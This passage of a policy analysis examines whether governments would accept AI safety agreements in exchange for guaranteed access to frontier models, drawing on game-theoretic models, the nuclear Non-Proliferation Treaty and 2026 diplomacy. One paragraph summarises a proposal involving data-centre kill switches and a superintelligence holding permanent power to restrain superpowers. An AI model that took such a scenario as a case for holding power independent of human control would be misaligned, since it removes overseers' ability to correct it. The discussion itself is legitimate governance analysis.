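| Trusted supplier, good open models | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 9 | 6.8 | Stays out |
| After a cut-off, with penalties for outsiders | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | Joins |

A sudden cut-off gives governments a reason to lower their estimates of *p*, which they cannot observe directly. The directive of June 2026 gave them one, because Anthropic could not keep supplying its customers once Washington told it to stop. If a government thinks there is a 90% chance that a company would honour its contract and a 60% chance that Washington would let it, *p* is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the country stays out. However, the order lasted less than three weeks, so a government that saw it as a one-off might barely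 change its estimate.

A broken promise can also leave a country worse off than no promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around shared benefits would be more vulnerable if the supplier withdrew them. If a country had closed its own AI programme when it joined, and would therefore lose 5 if it lost access, *p* would have to exceed about 0.73.

Good open-weight models raise *R* and lower *B*, because frontier access adds less to what a country already has. In the table's example, the country would stay out even if it were certain the promise would be kept, since 2 + 6 is less than 9. Access is therefore a weaker reward for a country that mostly sells routine claims processing than for one that sells advanced software. Each good open model that a Chinese company publishes makes it harder for the US government to persuade countries to sign an agreement in exchange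 for access.

Penalties for outsiders lower *R*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a certification scheme in which certified countries would have to limit trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such limits could badly hurt an uncertified exporter of knowledge work if its customers' governments counted a claim processed by an AI agent as an AI product. But a country that signs only to avoid a penalty has little reason to stay once it finds another supplier.

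### Lost export jobs and support at home

Access is valuable to India and the Philippines in large part because their suppliers might lose contracts without it, and this risk raises *B*. But access can't save jobs that AI replaces everywhere. In the earlier claims example, guaranteed access would matter to the 133 checkers who stay but do little for the 867 clerks who lose their jobs and can still vote.

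Dennis and colleagues warn that unemployment could provoke a backlash against AI. Voters who blame AI for lost jobs might welcome a treaty that slows its development, but they might also punish their government for signing one that seems to serve American companies. If *p* is 0.7 in the example, joining is worth 9 and staying out is worth 8. A government that expected to lose more than 1 in support at home by signing would refuse. Job losses could therefore decide a close case, although nobody has measured how large their effect would be.

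Money might help dismissed clerks more than access to AI models would, since a former clerk in Manila can spend a cash transfer but has little use for an API. Besides sharing access, Dennis and colleagues consider sharing the inputs to AI, such as chips and training courses, and sharing profits, for example through cash transfers or a global fund. Companies, however, have more reason to sell access abroad than to give their profits away.

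Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. If they are right, making a poor country earn access by signing a treaty is hard to justify. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it loses force once people's basic needs are met. That argument would support medical AI for a Kenyan clinic far better than coding agents for a Bangalore software company.

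### Making the promise hard to break

The forms of sharing that are hardest to revoke also help the recipient compete the most. For example, downloaded model weights might bring a country close enough to the frontier to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Dennis and colleagues raise this danger about sharing technology in general.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) analyzes bargains that would hold without a court to enforce them. In its mathematical model, two rivals choose in each period whether to do research. Discoveries bring immediate benefits but can cause accidents that hurt both sides, and one discovery may eventually produce a "transformative" AI that gives the side that made it a large advantage. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops its own research. If the leader breaks its word, the laggard resumes its research.

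Sharing discoveries can persuade a lagging country not to race when cash payments would fail. If the laggard takes cash and stops its research, it falls further behind each year, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the gap roughly constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race. API access probably resembles cash in this respect, because a customer learns little about how to build the model.

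Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. A laggard just behind the leader prefers to race, and a leader far ahead has no need to share. The Philippines could not threaten to build a frontier model, so it would need other leverage to get such an offer.

Forethought has a plan to give middle powers that leverage. The plan is for democracies that matter to the AI industry, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and is based on the view that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China. Under the plan, they would demand the same commercial terms as American companies and, if Washington refused, be prepared to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States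 withdrew access.

Forethought's fallback is for middle powers to insist that any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. The plan's author admits that this might require Washington to hand power permanently to an AI, and that other countries would struggle to verify it. The plan's earlier steps might raise *p* by attaching serious consequences to a broken promise. But a group of allies that threatened to supply China could also scare Washington away from an agreement. The author says stronger middle powers might press the superpowers to slow down, or might add to the competition.

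A treaty could make promises more reliable without such threats by limiting how suddenly members could lose access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes penalties that rise in steps, so that a country that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring and would lose its certification only if the violation continued. Governments could then judge *p* partly from their own behaviour, which they can't do when an order arrives without a published procedure.

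### Races between the leading powers

An agreement to limit the most dangerous AI would need the United States and China more than anyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. *W* is the winner's advantage and lies between 0 and 1. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and finds that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

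A simplified version shows why. Suppose two equal states each have an even chance of winning safely if both pause. A state that races while the other pauses wins 80% of the time if there is no catastrophe. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), pausing is better only when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.2 times the value of winning. If *W* is 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.54 times the value of winning.

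A believable promise to share AI with the loser would lower *W*. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) supports the same conclusion with a different model, in which races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

Denying a rival access to frontier AI could make a race safer or more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if a laggard is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it avoids risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard is more likely to cut corners on safety. American chip controls probably make China both less capable and more hostile, so this model alone can't show whether they reduce the danger.

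Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race, and if it is high enough, the leader slows down. In between, either outcome is stable. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, each is more tempted to build a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, restricting a model to approved American organisations could make an agreement harder, because China would know less about what the model can do.

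The leader also has to want the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a country likely to win a race may prefer to stay out of a treaty, but that it might join even with an 80% chance of winning. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone, and that losing and disaster are both worth nothing. Racing is then worth 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) times the value of winning, so the leader joins unless winning is worth more than about 1.6 times as much as the treaty. If it is, the laggard could offer concessions to make the treaty more attractive.

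### The nuclear bargain

The usual precedent for trading access for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Other governments objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, and American intelligence thought several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, as Stafford and Trager recount in *The IAEA Solution*.

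Nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about forty could have built them. Stafford and Trager cite research by Gibbons, who found that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some governments to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because most suppliers began to require this after India's nuclear test in 1974. American protection of allies also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. Other studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, but one of these studies also found that members of the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. This evidence favours granting access with conditions over granting it without them.

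Many countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. The NPT sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises all still have arsenals. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has joined it. India never signed the NPT, which it considers discriminatory, and in 2008 the main suppliers agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology anyway. India's government might conclude that an important enough country can reject the treaty and still receive the benefits of signing it.

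The NPT has nevertheless kept nearly all its members. According to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, admits that the system has failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb but still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have". Each member has a strong reason to stay, because leaving could prompt its neighbours to build bombs too, so *S* is large in the condition for joining. The Philippines would have much less reason to join an AI agreement for its own safety, since its refusal would not prompt any neighbour to start training frontier models.

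Peaceful use is also harder to separate from dangerous use in AI than in nuclear technology. The same model can process claims and find software flaws, and filters meant to separate the two also refuse some harmless requests. If the supplier withdraws, a power reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it holds, but a hosted model stops within hours. Most nuclear suppliers eventually required their customers to accept similar conditions. American and Chinese AI developers have not agreed on shared conditions, so a country that dislikes Washington's terms can download a Chinese model.

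Rivals may find it hard to share even safety techniques. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. For the more complex technologies, cooperation required a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

### What governments said and did in 2026

Access to AI was a theme of the summit India hosted in New Delhi in February. By early June, a few governments had gained access to restricted models such as Mythos Preview by dealing directly with the developers, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its results. Anthropic offered the European Union access after talks, and OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own cyber model. Chatham House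 urged countries still excluded to coordinate, partly through the existing network of government AI safety bodies.

G7 leaders met in France days after the June directive. Allies arrived "unsettled", according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan (2026), *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Delegates discussed exempting a few "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

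RUSI considered the summit inconclusive. Washington lifted the order for everyone two weeks later, under a settlement with Anthropic rather than with its allies. The allies had been asking for relief from a restriction, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether governments would accept safety rules in exchange for access.

Excluded countries might turn to China as a rival supplier. On the summit's last day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation Beijing was working to set up. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's cheap or free models with the G7's talk of trusted partners. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. But price explains much of these models' appeal, and Singapore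 chose Qwen before the June directive. China's commitment to openness also has limits, since its ministries proposed export controls on AI technology in October.

American control of access also affected relations within NATO, whose leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*) reported beforehand that European allies were demanding models with advanced cyber abilities, but that the subject would barely come up at the official summit. The US government had switched between export controls and wider access for allies, which makes it harder for those allies to estimate *p*.

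In September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, France launched its own declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its signatories to a shared interest in AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA called the declaration too weak.

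The Paris Call aims to make AI widely available, but the two governments that could do most to prevent this, the United States and China, did not sign it. Neither did Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, but the US Commerce Department could still order them to stop supplying foreign customers.

A week after the Paris Call, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the Financial Times. The June cut-off evidently did not end all cooperation with Washington. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, predicted that if the superpowers restricted their best models, middle powers would have to choose a patron and prove that they could prevent leaks. The pact fits that prediction,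 but its members may want protection from China whatever access to models they receive.

The United States and China have also been talking, although Washington restricts China's access to AI more tightly than almost any other country's. Chatham House reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to reopen a government dialogue on AI safety that had been paused since 2024. By September the two governments had set one up. Each may fear the other's accidents enough to talk without any promise of access. In the earlier example, a country that expected no access would still join if *S* rose from 2 to more than 8. But a dialogue is a much smaller step than a treaty, because it doesn't commit either side to limit its models.
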